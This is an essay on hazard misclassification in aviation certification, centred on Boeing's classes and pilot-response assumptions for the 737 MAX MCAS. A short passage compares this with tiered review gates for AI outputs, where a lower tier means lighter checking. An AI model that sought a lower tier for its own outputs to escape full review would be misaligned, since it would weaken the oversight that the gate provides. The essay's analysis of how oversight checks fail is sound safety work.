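# Hazard misclassification as a route around stricter safety checks: the Boeing 737 MAX and tiered gates for AI outputs

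## How a hazard class decides how much checking a system gets

Hazard classification sorts the ways a system can fail by how much harm each would do, so that engineers and regulators can check the most harmful ones most strictly. A well-documented case of misclassification is the Boeing 737 MAX, a single-aisle airliner. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. On both flights, one of the two sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, read falsely high. The false reading activated a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

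Boeing added MCAS because the MAX has larger engines than the 737 model it descends from, and tests showed that they tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, described how MCAS worked in its September 2019 *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. MCAS came on when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and either sensor's angle-of-attack reading exceeded a threshold. It moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down, and moved it back once the angle fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. A broken sensor could keep giving a high reading even after the nose dropped, so this cycle could repeat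 indefinitely.

The flight recorders captured that cycle. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout. The stabilizer moved nose-down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered each movement, though only partly for the last few. On the Ethiopian flight, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. The crew apparently cut power to the stabilizer motor, had to hold the nose up by force, and later switched the motor back on. The nose went down again five seconds after their last trim input.

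### Failure conditions and their classes

Aviation rules grade *failure conditions* rather than the faults that cause them. A failure condition is a way a function can fail, described by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. For example, an uncommanded nose-down movement of the stabilizer is a failure condition, and a bad sensor is one of its possible causes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft design in the United States. Its current guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), requires the description to also account for the phase of flight, adverse conditions and outside events.

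Engineers rate the severity of a failure condition as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and this rating is its *hazard class*. (A fifth label, "no safety effect", covers failures such as the loss of in-flight entertainment.) Each class limits how often the failure condition may occur. For software, it also sets an assurance level, which determines how strictly the developer has to work. The amount of checking that a class triggers is its *tier*.

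| Hazard class | Effects | Probability ceiling per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 10⁻³ (for reference only) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work for the crew; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; a crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the pilots | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
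| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹, and no single failure may cause it | A |

The ceilings for the three most severe classes differ by a factor of 100 from one class to the next. For example, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours will log 300 million hours. Over the life of that fleet, a major failure condition at its ceiling would occur about 3,000 times, a hazardous one about 30 times, and a catastrophic one probably never.

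The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted the total rate of severe accidents caused by systems to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft proved onerous and rather impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA still uses these values because, it says, they have worked acceptably in service. It also warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

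The FAA expects more analysis from the manufacturer as the class of a failure condition becomes more severe. For a minor failure condition, it expects little more than a reasoned review of the design and installation to confirm that the function is independent of others. For a major one, the manufacturer can often point to a similar system with a good service record, or argue without numbers that the failure will be rare. Each hazardous or catastrophic failure condition normally needs its own detailed safety analysis, usually with calculated probabilities. Exceptions exist for very simple and conventional installations, and for complex ones that the manufacturer can prove are closely similar to a design that already complies.

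A probability ceiling means little for software, which doesn't wear out but can fail because of mistakes in its code or requirements. The FAA accepts that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, so it looks for disciplined development, with more rigor when the possible failure is more severe. The usual standard for this is DO-178, published by the US standards body RTCA. At level D, the developer plans the work and tests the program against its top-level requirements. Level C adds detailed requirements, tests against those too, and evidence that the tests ran every statement in the code. At level B, the tests must also exercise both outcomes of every decision in the code, and people other than the author must do more of the checking. Level A adds evidence that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Even at level A, the checks mostly compare code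 with requirements, so they are a weak defense against mistakes in the requirements themselves.

Despite these numbers and levels, choosing a class is a matter of judgement. The FAA calls this step "necessarily qualitative", whereas engineers can assess the probability of a failure condition with or without numbers. Minor, major and hazardous differ largely in whether the effects are "slight", "significant" or "large". The line between major and hazardous also depends on whether the failure gives the pilots a lot more to do, or so much more that nobody can count on them to do it properly. An engineer who is optimistic about pilots will choose major where a pessimist would choose hazardous, and the permitted failure rate is a hundred times higher for major.

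### From the first analysis to the last test

The work runs in a fixed order, at least on paper.

1. Functional hazard assessment (FHA). Early in the project, engineers list what the aircraft and its systems are supposed to do, ask what would happen if each function failed or misbehaved, and give every failure condition a hazard class.
2. Preliminary system safety assessment. They take the proposed design and work out what each part must achieve for the whole to meet the requirements of its class: how reliable a sensor has to be, whether it needs a backup, which software level applies.
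3. Design. The manufacturer and its suppliers build to those requirements.
4. Final system safety assessment (SSA). With the real design and real failure rates in hand, engineers show that it meets the requirements. They work upward from each component that might fail, and downward from each serious failure condition to whatever could cause it. The second method is called a fault tree.
5. Verification. Ground, simulator and flight tests check the finished system, and the FAA, or a manufacturer's employee acting on its behalf, decides whether the manufacturer has shown compliance.

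If the class assigned in step 1 is too low, none of the later steps correct it. In an invented example, a function depends on one sensor, which fails in a way that wrongly activates the function once in 200,000 flight hours, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the FHA classes the wrong activation as major, the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour and one sensor is enough. The preliminary assessment then requires no backup, the final SSA correctly shows that the failure rate is under the limit, and the tests confirm that the system meets its requirements.

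If the same failure condition were classed as catastrophic, the design would fail the check for two reasons. The failure is 5,000 times too frequent, and a single fault can cause it. The engineers would have to change the design, for example by adding a second sensor and letting the function act only when both agree. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that both fail this way in the same hour is 5 × 10⁻⁶ squared, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is well under the limit of 10⁻⁹. The hardware and the arithmetic were sound in both versions, and only the class differed. Nobody in the first version broke a rule after setting the class.

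Roughly as the NTSB describes it, the hazard classes assigned in the functional hazard assessment (FHA) drive the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training. Once Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as major, it then only had to verify that the supporting systems met the requirements for a major hazard.

The process offers chances to catch a wrong class. The FAA wants manufacturers to update the FHA as the design develops, and to check both that the safety requirements are correct and that the design meets them. It notes that the class may need support from tests or simulation when a failure's effects are complex, and warns that failure conditions that look minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. But each of these safeguards depends on someone reconsidering a class that the project has treated as settled, often after the hardware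 exists. A low class also makes it less likely that anyone will do the detailed analysis that might have exposed the mistake, because the FAA normally expects that analysis for hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions, while a service record is often enough for a major one.

### The American and European texts, and the 2024 revision

The legal basis for this in the United States is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The version that applied to the MAX set criteria from 1970, with only two levels. Any failure condition that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" had to be extremely improbable. Any other failure condition that would reduce the capability of the aircraft, or the crew's ability to cope, had to be improbable. This version did not mention the hazardous class or single failures.

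The European text, in force since October 2003, was stricter as written. A catastrophic failure condition had to be extremely improbable and could not result from a single failure. A hazardous one had to be extremely remote (10⁻⁷), and a major one had to be remote (10⁻⁵). Under the American wording, a failure that overwhelmed the crew and killed a few passengers could fall in the same legal category as one that only added to the pilots' workload, as long as the aircraft could still land.

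In practice the gap was narrower, because the 1988 FAA guidance that Boeing worked from implied an intermediate class, "severe major", that did much the same job as "hazardous". Boeing's assessment of MCAS had all four classes available. The guidance rests on a "fail-safe" concept, which requires designers to consider the effects of failures, and of combinations of failures, when they define a safe design. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that revised the American text, quotes the 1988 position that a failure condition resulting from a single failure generally "cannot be accepted as being extremely improbable". Separate American rules on flight controls required the aircraft to stay controllable after any single failure, without exceptional skill or strength from the pilot.

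The European sentence about single failures probably would not have stopped MCAS. Boeing already had to show compliance with both the European and American texts to get approval on both sides of the Atlantic. The European bar on single failures covers only the catastrophic class, so it does not protect against a failure condition that the manufacturer has put in a lower class.

The 2024 rule took effect on 26 September of that year and brought the American text close to the European one. It defines the major, hazardous and catastrophic classes in law and writes in the bar on single failures. It also goes after latent failures, meaning failures that nobody notices when they happen. Until then, as the FAA acknowledged, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that needed only one more to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant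 latent failures where that is practical, and otherwise keep them as short-lived as possible. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, three further conditions apply:

- adding more fault tolerance must be impractical;
- once one failure is hidden in the aircraft, the chance of the rest happening must still be remote;
- the combined probability of the hidden failures must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

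A hidden failure at that limit, paired with an active one at 10⁻⁶ per hour, gives the familiar 10⁻⁹.

The accompanying guidance, AC 25.1309-1B, replaced the 1988 document three days after the FAA published the rule. It carries out Congress's instruction, in a 2020 law on aircraft certification, that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilot response times. Manufacturers that rely on the crew to reduce the effects of a failure should now also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all.

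The revision did less for the first step, the choice of class. Canada's regulator proposed that any death should make a failure condition catastrophic, but the FAA declined, citing long-standing practice and the need to match Europe. The hazardous class is defined partly by a "small number" of deaths, and in a note to its draft the FAA had specified that this meant one. It removed the note after Boeing, Airbus and others objected that it was too restrictive. Manufacturers have interpreted the phrase differently depending on the size of the aircraft and the fleet, and the FAA will continue to accept that. There may be good reasons for this, since nobody can confidently predict whether a given failure will kill one person or three. But the boundary between hazardous and catastrophic, the strictest class, still depends partly on interpretation, and the manufacturer interprets it first.

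*Down-classification* means giving something a lower hazard class than its possible effects warrant. The term covers both honest mistakes and choices that save somebody work, because the resulting aircraft is the same either way.

The same problem can arise outside aviation, wherever fully checking everything would be too expensive, and the outputs of AI systems are a clear example. A *gate* is a check that an AI output must pass before it takes effect, for instance before a change to a program goes live or a payment leaves an account. The *proposer* is the AI model or the team running it, which submits the output to the gate. For a change to a program, a full check might have an engineer read every line, run the change in an isolated copy of the system and work out what would happen if it went wrong. If that takes half an hour and the model submits 2,000 changes a day, the gate needs 1,000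 hours of skilled work daily, or about 125 engineers, many of whom would spend the day on minor changes such as spelling corrections. Automatic reviewers reduce that work, but they also take time and computing power, and a thorough one takes more than a quick one. Concorde's regulators gave up on adding up every hazard for just one type of aircraft, and an organization that faces thousands of outputs a day will be under much stronger pressure to sort them into tiers first and keep the full check for those that look dangerous.

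## What class Boeing gave MCAS and what that class allowed

Boeing gave MCAS three hazard classes because it could fail in different ways and in different parts of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and maneuvers in which an aircraft flies. The NTSB read the relevant parts of Boeing's safety analysis and found that Boeing had classed unintended activation in the normal envelope as major, including activation that caused a full-length movement of the stabilizer. That failure condition matches the two crashes.

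The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported the other two classes in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS as hazardous in the operational envelope, which includes conditions that airline flights rarely meet. It classed the loss of MCAS as minor.

| Failure condition | Hazard class | Ceiling per flight hour |
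|---|---|---|
| Unintended activation, normal envelope | Major | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Unintended activation, operational envelope | Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Loss of MCAS | Minor | about 10⁻³ |

The public cannot check these classes against Boeing's own list because the FAA withheld the hazard findings from the copy of the analysis it released. The released copy includes the text of the regulations and Boeing's conclusion that the changes to the stabilizer trim system complied with all of them.

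According to the NTSB, Boeing chose the major class on the assumption that pilots would recognize the movement and correct it promptly.

Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as minor even though it could not have certified the MAX without the system. According to the FAA (2020), without MCAS the control column would have felt lighter than the rules allow near a stall and in tight turns. But pilots seldom fly in those conditions, and an aircraft can break a handling rule without being dangerous. During the joint review, Boeing flew tight turns to about 2g with the whole speed trim system off, including MCAS, and found nothing unsafe. Tests after the crashes confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall behavior complied with the rules with or without MCAS.

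The Joint Authorities Technical Review made the narrower criticism that, because a minor classification requires no probability calculation, it was unclear whether MCAS was reliable enough for Boeing to use it to comply with the handling rules. This is a fair criticism of the paperwork, but the crashes resulted from MCAS activating when it should not have.

### How a warning light can move a class

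A hazard class describes a failure's effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, which depends partly on what the crew knows. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* quotes an internal Boeing email of 27 May 2014 about whether to annunciate an MCAS failure, which means alerting the crew with a light or a message. "With annunciation, failure is minor," the email said. "Without annunciation, failure is major."

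"Failure" here most likely means MCAS not working when needed. Boeing considered a light for that case in 2012 but later dropped it. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial airplane division, told Congress that the existing SPEED TRIM FAIL light had taken over that function. The email is therefore little help in determining the class for unintended activation, but it is a clear example of a design choice changing a hazard class.

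If a warning light comes on, the crew knows that MCAS has stopped working and can avoid tight turns and very slow flight. Without the light, they might find out only when the control column went slack near a stall. The light therefore changes the classification of the same fault from major to minor, which raises the permitted failure rate from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ per hour, a factor of 100.

Adding a warning is a normal and proper way to make a failure less harmful, and the rules for stability systems already required one for any failure that could be unsafe if the pilot did not know about it. But the email shows that Boeing staff knew which class each design would lead to before they chose one. Someone who wants the lower class can then look for the smallest feature that justifies it. The email raised the question of whether Boeing could leave the warning out ("after all, what would the crew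 do?") or use the SPEED TRIM FAIL light, and noted that the speed trim system was "not all that reliable". It did not explain why that mattered, but a light that often comes on for other reasons gives a crew less information.

A warning also has to work on the real aircraft. The MAX's AOA DISAGREE alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. In October 2017, according to emails in the House Transportation Committee's *Boeing Records (First Set)*, a Boeing employee told colleagues that a coding error had disabled the alert on every aircraft whose owner had not bought an optional gauge. Boeing staff considered sending airlines a bulletin but decided against it because they did not regard the error as a safety-of-flight issue and had no specific instructions to give crews. Boeing did not cite this alert when it later gave the NTSB its reasons for the major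 class. If it had, the class would have depended on a warning that many pilots could never have seen.

### Exposure credit

For the hazardous class, Boeing also took *exposure credit*, which means accepting a higher failure rate because the dangerous circumstances are rare. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had put the chance of an aircraft being in the operational envelope at 10⁻³, or one in 1,000, and multiplied the failure rate of the system by it. The product had to stay within the hazardous ceiling:

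failure rate × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷ per hour

failure rate ≤ 10⁻⁴ per hour

With the credit, the system itself was allowed one unintended activation in 10,000 flight hours. That is ten times the limit for a major failure condition, one in 100,000, even though major is the less severe class.

The same system also had to meet the major ceiling of 10⁻⁵ per hour in normal flight, where this credit does not apply. That was the stricter of the two requirements, because a system that only just met it would produce the hazardous failure condition at a calculated rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, a tenth of the rate allowed. The hazardous class therefore did not make the numerical requirement any stricter. Without the credit, it would have made the requirement 100 times stricter, which over the 300 million flight hours in the earlier example would mean 30 unintended activations instead of 3,000.

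The reviewers objected that the figure came from a method in the FAA's flight test guide that, in their view, is meant for choosing which cases test pilots should fly to evaluate an aircraft's handling. They said using it to meet a safety ceiling was not standard industry practice. They also found that Boeing had combined parts of several FAA guidance documents without fully following any of them, and that no certification document they reviewed recorded which parts applied. They thought the FAA should have put its agreement to this approach in writing.

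The objection is a good one. A rough figure is good enough for choosing test flights, where the worst result is probably a badly chosen test, but using the same figure in a safety calculation permits a failure rate 1,000 times higher.

The multiplication is also doubtful because it treats the failure and the circumstances as independent. A broken sensor can stay broken for the rest of the flight, and the aircraft is more likely to enter the operational envelope at some point during that time than to be in it at any given moment. An unwanted nose-down movement also makes the aircraft descend and speed up, so the failure itself may take it out of the normal envelope.

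Exposure credit can be sound. If a failure does harm only in severe icing, it makes sense to count how often aircraft meet severe icing, provided that someone measured the figure for that purpose and the failure does not cause those conditions. But the credit probably did not determine the outcome of the two accident flights. MCAS first activated on both during an ordinary climb after takeoff, and the NTSB matched the crashes to the failure condition that Boeing had classed as major in the normal envelope.

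### Would a higher class have forced a second sensor?

A common claim about the MAX is that a higher class would have made Boeing use a second sensor. The aircraft already had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. The missing piece was software to compare them. The claim depends on four premises:

- Boeing would have applied the higher class to the normal envelope, where the crashes began.
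- A single sensor could not have met the requirements of that class.
- The analysis would have used a realistic failure rate for the sensor, without credits that cancel the stricter ceiling.
- Boeing would have responded by comparing the sensors, and not in some other way.

If Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as catastrophic, it would have had great difficulty arguing that one sensor was enough, because European rules bar any single failure from causing a catastrophe and FAA guidance is similar. A single sensor can fail in several ways. A bird can bend its vane, or a repair shop can set it wrongly, as happened to the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft.

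The claim is much weaker for the hazardous class, which that bar does not cover, because Boeing did class unintended MCAS activation as hazardous in the operational envelope, and MCAS still relied on one sensor. If Boeing had used the same class in the normal envelope without exposure credit, it would have had to show that a sensor fails in this way less than once in ten million hours. That would probably have been hard, but the single-sensor design could have passed with an optimistic estimate of the failure rate.

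Boeing had other ways to reduce the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS lacked "fault tolerant features, such as sensors voting or limits of authority". Sensor voting means comparing several readings so that one bad sensor cannot determine the outcome. A limit of authority caps how far the system can move the stabilizer, so that a wrong activation stays manageable. With a tight enough cap, Boeing could have met the requirements of a stricter class while keeping the single sensor.

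In the same finding, the reviewers wrote that such features would have limited the effects of a failure "consistent with the hazard classification". They evidently thought the design fell short even of the classes Boeing had assigned. If so, MCAS needed other changes besides a better class.

Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as a minor failure condition, which makes it harder to understand why the software didn't compare two sensors. Software that compares them has to switch MCAS off when they disagree, so MCAS is lost more often. In the earlier invented example, each sensor wrongly reads high 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. With two sensors, these errors would switch MCAS off about 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is 100 times below the ceiling for a minor failure condition. But the rate of unintended activation would fall from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

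The separate rules on single failures in the flight controls applied regardless of hazard class. For stability systems, they also required that pilots be able to counteract such a failure initially by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way. The aircraft had to survive the loss of one sensor, but the rules did not require a second. Boeing met the requirement on paper by counting on the pilots to respond.

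Labeling MCAS a stall identification system might have restricted its design more than a different hazard class would have. Such a system signals to pilots that the wing is stalling, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that MCAS and related functions might amount to one. If they did, a design that a single failure could set off would not have met the FAA's accepted guidance for such systems. The reviewers did not settle the question, which depended on how the aircraft stalls without help from software.

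A severe class can even draw attention away from a problem. Boeing's separate analysis of single and multiple failures across the whole aircraft covered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives false readings. Boeing had already, and correctly, classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The reviewers found that this worst case did not adequately reveal what could happen when just one sensor gave false readings, the more common failure that brought down both aircraft.

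According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing engineers raised concerns in 2015 about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, and colleagues did not investigate them thoroughly enough. The chief project engineer who approved the MCAS design told the committee's staff that he had been unfamiliar with that reliance and with the system's ability to activate repeatedly. A higher hazard class might have helped by requiring a detailed analysis that senior people had to read. The joint reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design. This is a more modest case for a higher class, which makes close review more likely but does not guarantee how reviewers will respond to what they find.

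### An assessment written after the design

All of this assumes that Boeing followed the official process, in which the hazard class is set first and the design follows. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted this, reporting "a perception" that Boeing's functional hazard assessments (FHAs) documented a design that was already fixed. The FHAs covering MCAS were updated versions of reports for the previous 737, and it did not appear to the reviewers that Boeing had used them to find new hazards and design them out. The panel worded this cautiously and spent only two weeks on its intensive review of compliance documents, but its account fits what Boeing did with the single sensor.

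Engineers normally try to remove a hazard by design first, then to warn about it, and only then to rely on training and procedures. According to the reviewers, Boeing documented the system as it stood and concluded that training and procedures were enough. The FAA received the hazard information too late to influence the design, and then only as a summary, while the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

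A severe class adds little work if the FHA is done early, because engineers can plan for two sensors from the start. If the FHA is done after the design, the same class means new software, new tests and a delay. Whoever assigns the class then has a reason to find the existing design acceptable, even if nobody asks them to.

### What the FAA required before the MAX flew again

The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the design. The main changes were these:

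| Before | After |
|---|---|
| MCAS acted on one angle-of-attack sensor | The software compares both and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots trimmed | MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack goes high, and moves the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees |
| Repeated activations could leave the pilots unable to hold the nose up with the column | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the pitch with the column alone |
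| AOA DISAGREE worked only with the optional gauge | The alert works on every aircraft |
| A rare computer fault could move the stabilizer, and the crew had to react in time | Each flight control computer checks the other's trim commands and can block them |
| Some stabilizer wiring ran too close together | Boeing separated it in 12 areas of the aircraft |

Boeing also added or revised eight crew procedures, pilots had to complete new training, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service.

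The sensor comparison alone would very likely have prevented both crashes, because the two sensors' readings differed by far more than the 5.5-degree limit on both flights. When the difference is within the limit, the software uses the median of the two current readings and the value it used last, which limits the effect of a single fluctuating sensor.

The FAA also stopped relying on probability alone. It described the computer fault in the table as extremely remote, which is the highest probability allowed for a hazardous failure condition, but required a fix anyway because safe flight would have depended on how quickly the crew reacted. The joint reviewers had found that the original certification lacked an integrated safety analysis of the speed trim system and MCAS, and Boeing now prepared one. The FAA kept every approval of the MCAS changes for itself and spent more than 60,000 hours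 on the review, with over 40 people working full-time, which no regulator could do for every function on every aircraft.

Even the corrected MCAS keeps running on one sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and if one did occur, MCAS could make only a single movement of up to 2.5 degrees.

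## Counting on the pilot to justify a lower class

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it expected the pilots to stop the nose-down movement. If nobody intervenes, a system that keeps pushing the nose down will fly the aircraft into the ground, which is a catastrophic failure condition. Major is two classes below catastrophic, and its permitted failure rate is 10,000 times higher. *Response credit* means lowering a hazard class because a person is expected to notice the failure and correct it.

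In 2019 Boeing explained to the NTSB why it thought the credit was justified. Its argument comes down to four premises:

1. The failure is easy to recognize, because the trim wheel in the cockpit turns, the control column gets heavier and the aircraft leaves its flight path.
2. The controls can counter it. Pilots can return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches, which move the stabilizer until the column needs no force.
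3. The crew acts at once.
4. If the movement continues, the crew recognizes a runaway stabilizer, meaning one that keeps moving without a command, and follows the procedure for it.

The premises depend on one another. A crew that doesn't recognize the failure won't choose the right procedure, and a crew that acts late has to overcome a larger force.

### The official guidance behind the premises

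Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same four assumptions about flight control failures on all its models. The first was that pilots would readily recognize an uncommanded movement and could override it by using the controls normally, without a specific procedure. The second was that countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength. The third was that pilots would immediately relieve heavy control forces, for instance by re-trimming. The fourth was that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

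According to the NTSB, these assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. The one about skill and strength is a requirement that manufacturers must show their designs meet under those rules. Boeing listed it as an assumption, although it may have used it as a pass mark in its tests. The assumption about re-trimming came almost word for word from a passage in the FAA's 2012 flight test guide that defines short-term control forces. The guide assumes that pilots re-trim immediately, so those forces never last long. It also mentions forces that arise after a failure, so Boeing did not take the passage far out of context.

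The FAA's 1988 guidance also let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately, but the NTSB points out that this permission depended partly on the manufacturer showing that its controls and warnings kept crew errors to a minimum.

"Immediately" also needs a number. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seem to assume a correct response within four seconds: one to recognize the malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the expected movement before the pilot stepped in was small enough to overcome easily:

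0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds ≈ 1.1 degrees

The first activation lasted 10 seconds on the Lion Air accident flight and 9 seconds on the Ethiopian one. Even the shorter of these gives more than twice the expected movement:

0.27 degrees per second × 9 seconds ≈ 2.4 degrees

That is nearly the full 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command in one activation.

The four seconds come from instructions to test pilots, who often have to wait three seconds after recognizing a fault before they start to recover. They have to wait because they know which fault is coming and could otherwise react unrealistically fast. Manufacturers apparently turned this delay into an estimate of how quickly airline crews respond. The joint reviewers found no studies that supported the figures. They traced the three seconds to a time decades ago when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A manufacturer had to justify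 its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

### What Boeing left out of the simulator

Boeing tested its assumptions on pilots in its engineering simulator by making the stabilizer move at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS activation. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. According to the NTSB, Boeing wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

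On the real aircraft, a sensor that reads falsely high activates MCAS and sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also makes the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The stick shaker and both disagreement alerts came on during the two accident flights and during the flight before the Lion Air accident, when a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. These crews therefore had several problems to identify, rather than the single one given to the simulator pilots.

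The extra warnings can also disguise the failure. Satcom Guru, an engineer's blog about the accidents, explains that an active stall warning makes the column much heavier to pull. A heavy column was one of the three signs by which Boeing expected pilots to recognize the movement, so the stall warning gave them another explanation for it.

The movement in the simulator was also too small. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found that Boeing had simulated an unwanted activation only up to 0.6 degrees, the limit for high-speed flight, and never up to 2.5 degrees, the limit at low speed (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019, as quoted by Satcom Guru). Boeing considered a low-speed simulation unnecessary, partly because three seconds of movement, about 0.8 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, would not reach the limit. This reasoning is circular, because Boeing used the assumed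 response time to decide how much movement to examine. Pilots who took longer to respond would face more movement than Boeing had simulated.

At a meeting on 22 June 2016, Boeing staff discussed what a falsely high sensor reading would do. According to notes quoted in the House Transportation Committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), they concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react, and that "MCAS is small in comparison". They saw no need for a redesign. They apparently compared the size of the effects without asking whether a crew busy with the stick shaker would notice the trim wheel.

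### What the crews did

According to the NTSB, none of the three crews behaved as Boeing had assumed. The crew of the Lion Air accident flight never identified a runaway stabilizer. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stops MCAS from operating, but then retracted them and the nose-down movements resumed. Their manuals did not mention MCAS, so they had no way of knowing that the flaps mattered. In a typical runaway the stabilizer keeps moving, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed against it and started again five seconds later, so each correction would have seemed to work.

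The KNKT found that on both Lion Air flights the crew pulled the column within two or three seconds and then trimmed. On earlier Boeing jets, pulling the column would have been enough to stop the stabilizer motor. Satcom Guru explains that Boeing has fitted its jets since the 707 with a *column cutout switch*, which stops the motor when the pilot pulls against a nose-down movement. The switch also limits how far the stabilizer can move and leaves the pilot some column travel in reserve.

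MCAS overrode that switch, presumably because it was meant to work in maneuvers where the pilot is already pulling back. A MAX pilot therefore had to pull the column and also use the trim switches within the same few seconds. Satcom Guru argues that this change alone should have raised the class to hazardous. The argument is persuasive because a quick pull on the column had worked for 60 years partly due to the cutout switch, and Boeing kept its assumption about pilots even though MCAS overrode the switch.

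Pilots could probably still manage a single activation with the column. In simulator sessions after the Lion Air crash, KNKT participants needed significant force to hold the column after one activation. After two full activations with no re-trimming in between, one participant called the force "too heavy". The accident flight's recorder registered a pull of 103 pounds when the crew could no longer hold altitude, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that pilots would not need exceptional strength.

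Boeing had considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than one because it assumed that pilots would fully re-trim after each. The crews did not always fully re-trim. In a hypothetical case, pilots who correct 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree activation would be 2.5 degrees out of trim after five activations, the same as if they had left one activation uncorrected. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain started trimming about three seconds after the first activation ended, or roughly 12 seconds after it began, and corrected only part of it.

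The Ethiopian crew apparently carried out the central step of the runaway-stabilizer procedure, which is to cut power to the stabilizer motor with the cutout switches. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and with the motor off, pilots have to move the stabilizer by turning the trim wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that this gets harder as speed and the trim error increase. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces needed to turn the wheel when the reviewers tried it, and the MAX training syllabus did not specifically cover them.

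Pilots therefore had to re-trim with the motor before switching it off. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this kind of failure to the flight manual. The instructions said that pilots "can" use electric trim to relieve the force on the control column before using the cutout switches. Satcom Guru points out that "can" is a weak word for a step on which Boeing's whole assessment depended.

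### How long pilots take

Other evidence casts doubt on the four-second assumption. The joint reviewers cite several FAA studies in which general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. These studies are only a rough guide to airline crews, who have more training and usually fly in pairs.

In a NASA study, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that regularly come up in their training. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as presented in training and without warning. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events were presented in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came as a surprise. According to the joint reviewers, the pilots also took substantially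 longer to respond than the FAA's guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. The sample is small, but the result bears directly on Boeing's test, in which the pilots knew they were there to assess a failure.

On 1 November 2012, according to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about simulator runs in which the stabilizer ran away during a tight turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should keep the hazardous class or raise it to catastrophic because "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

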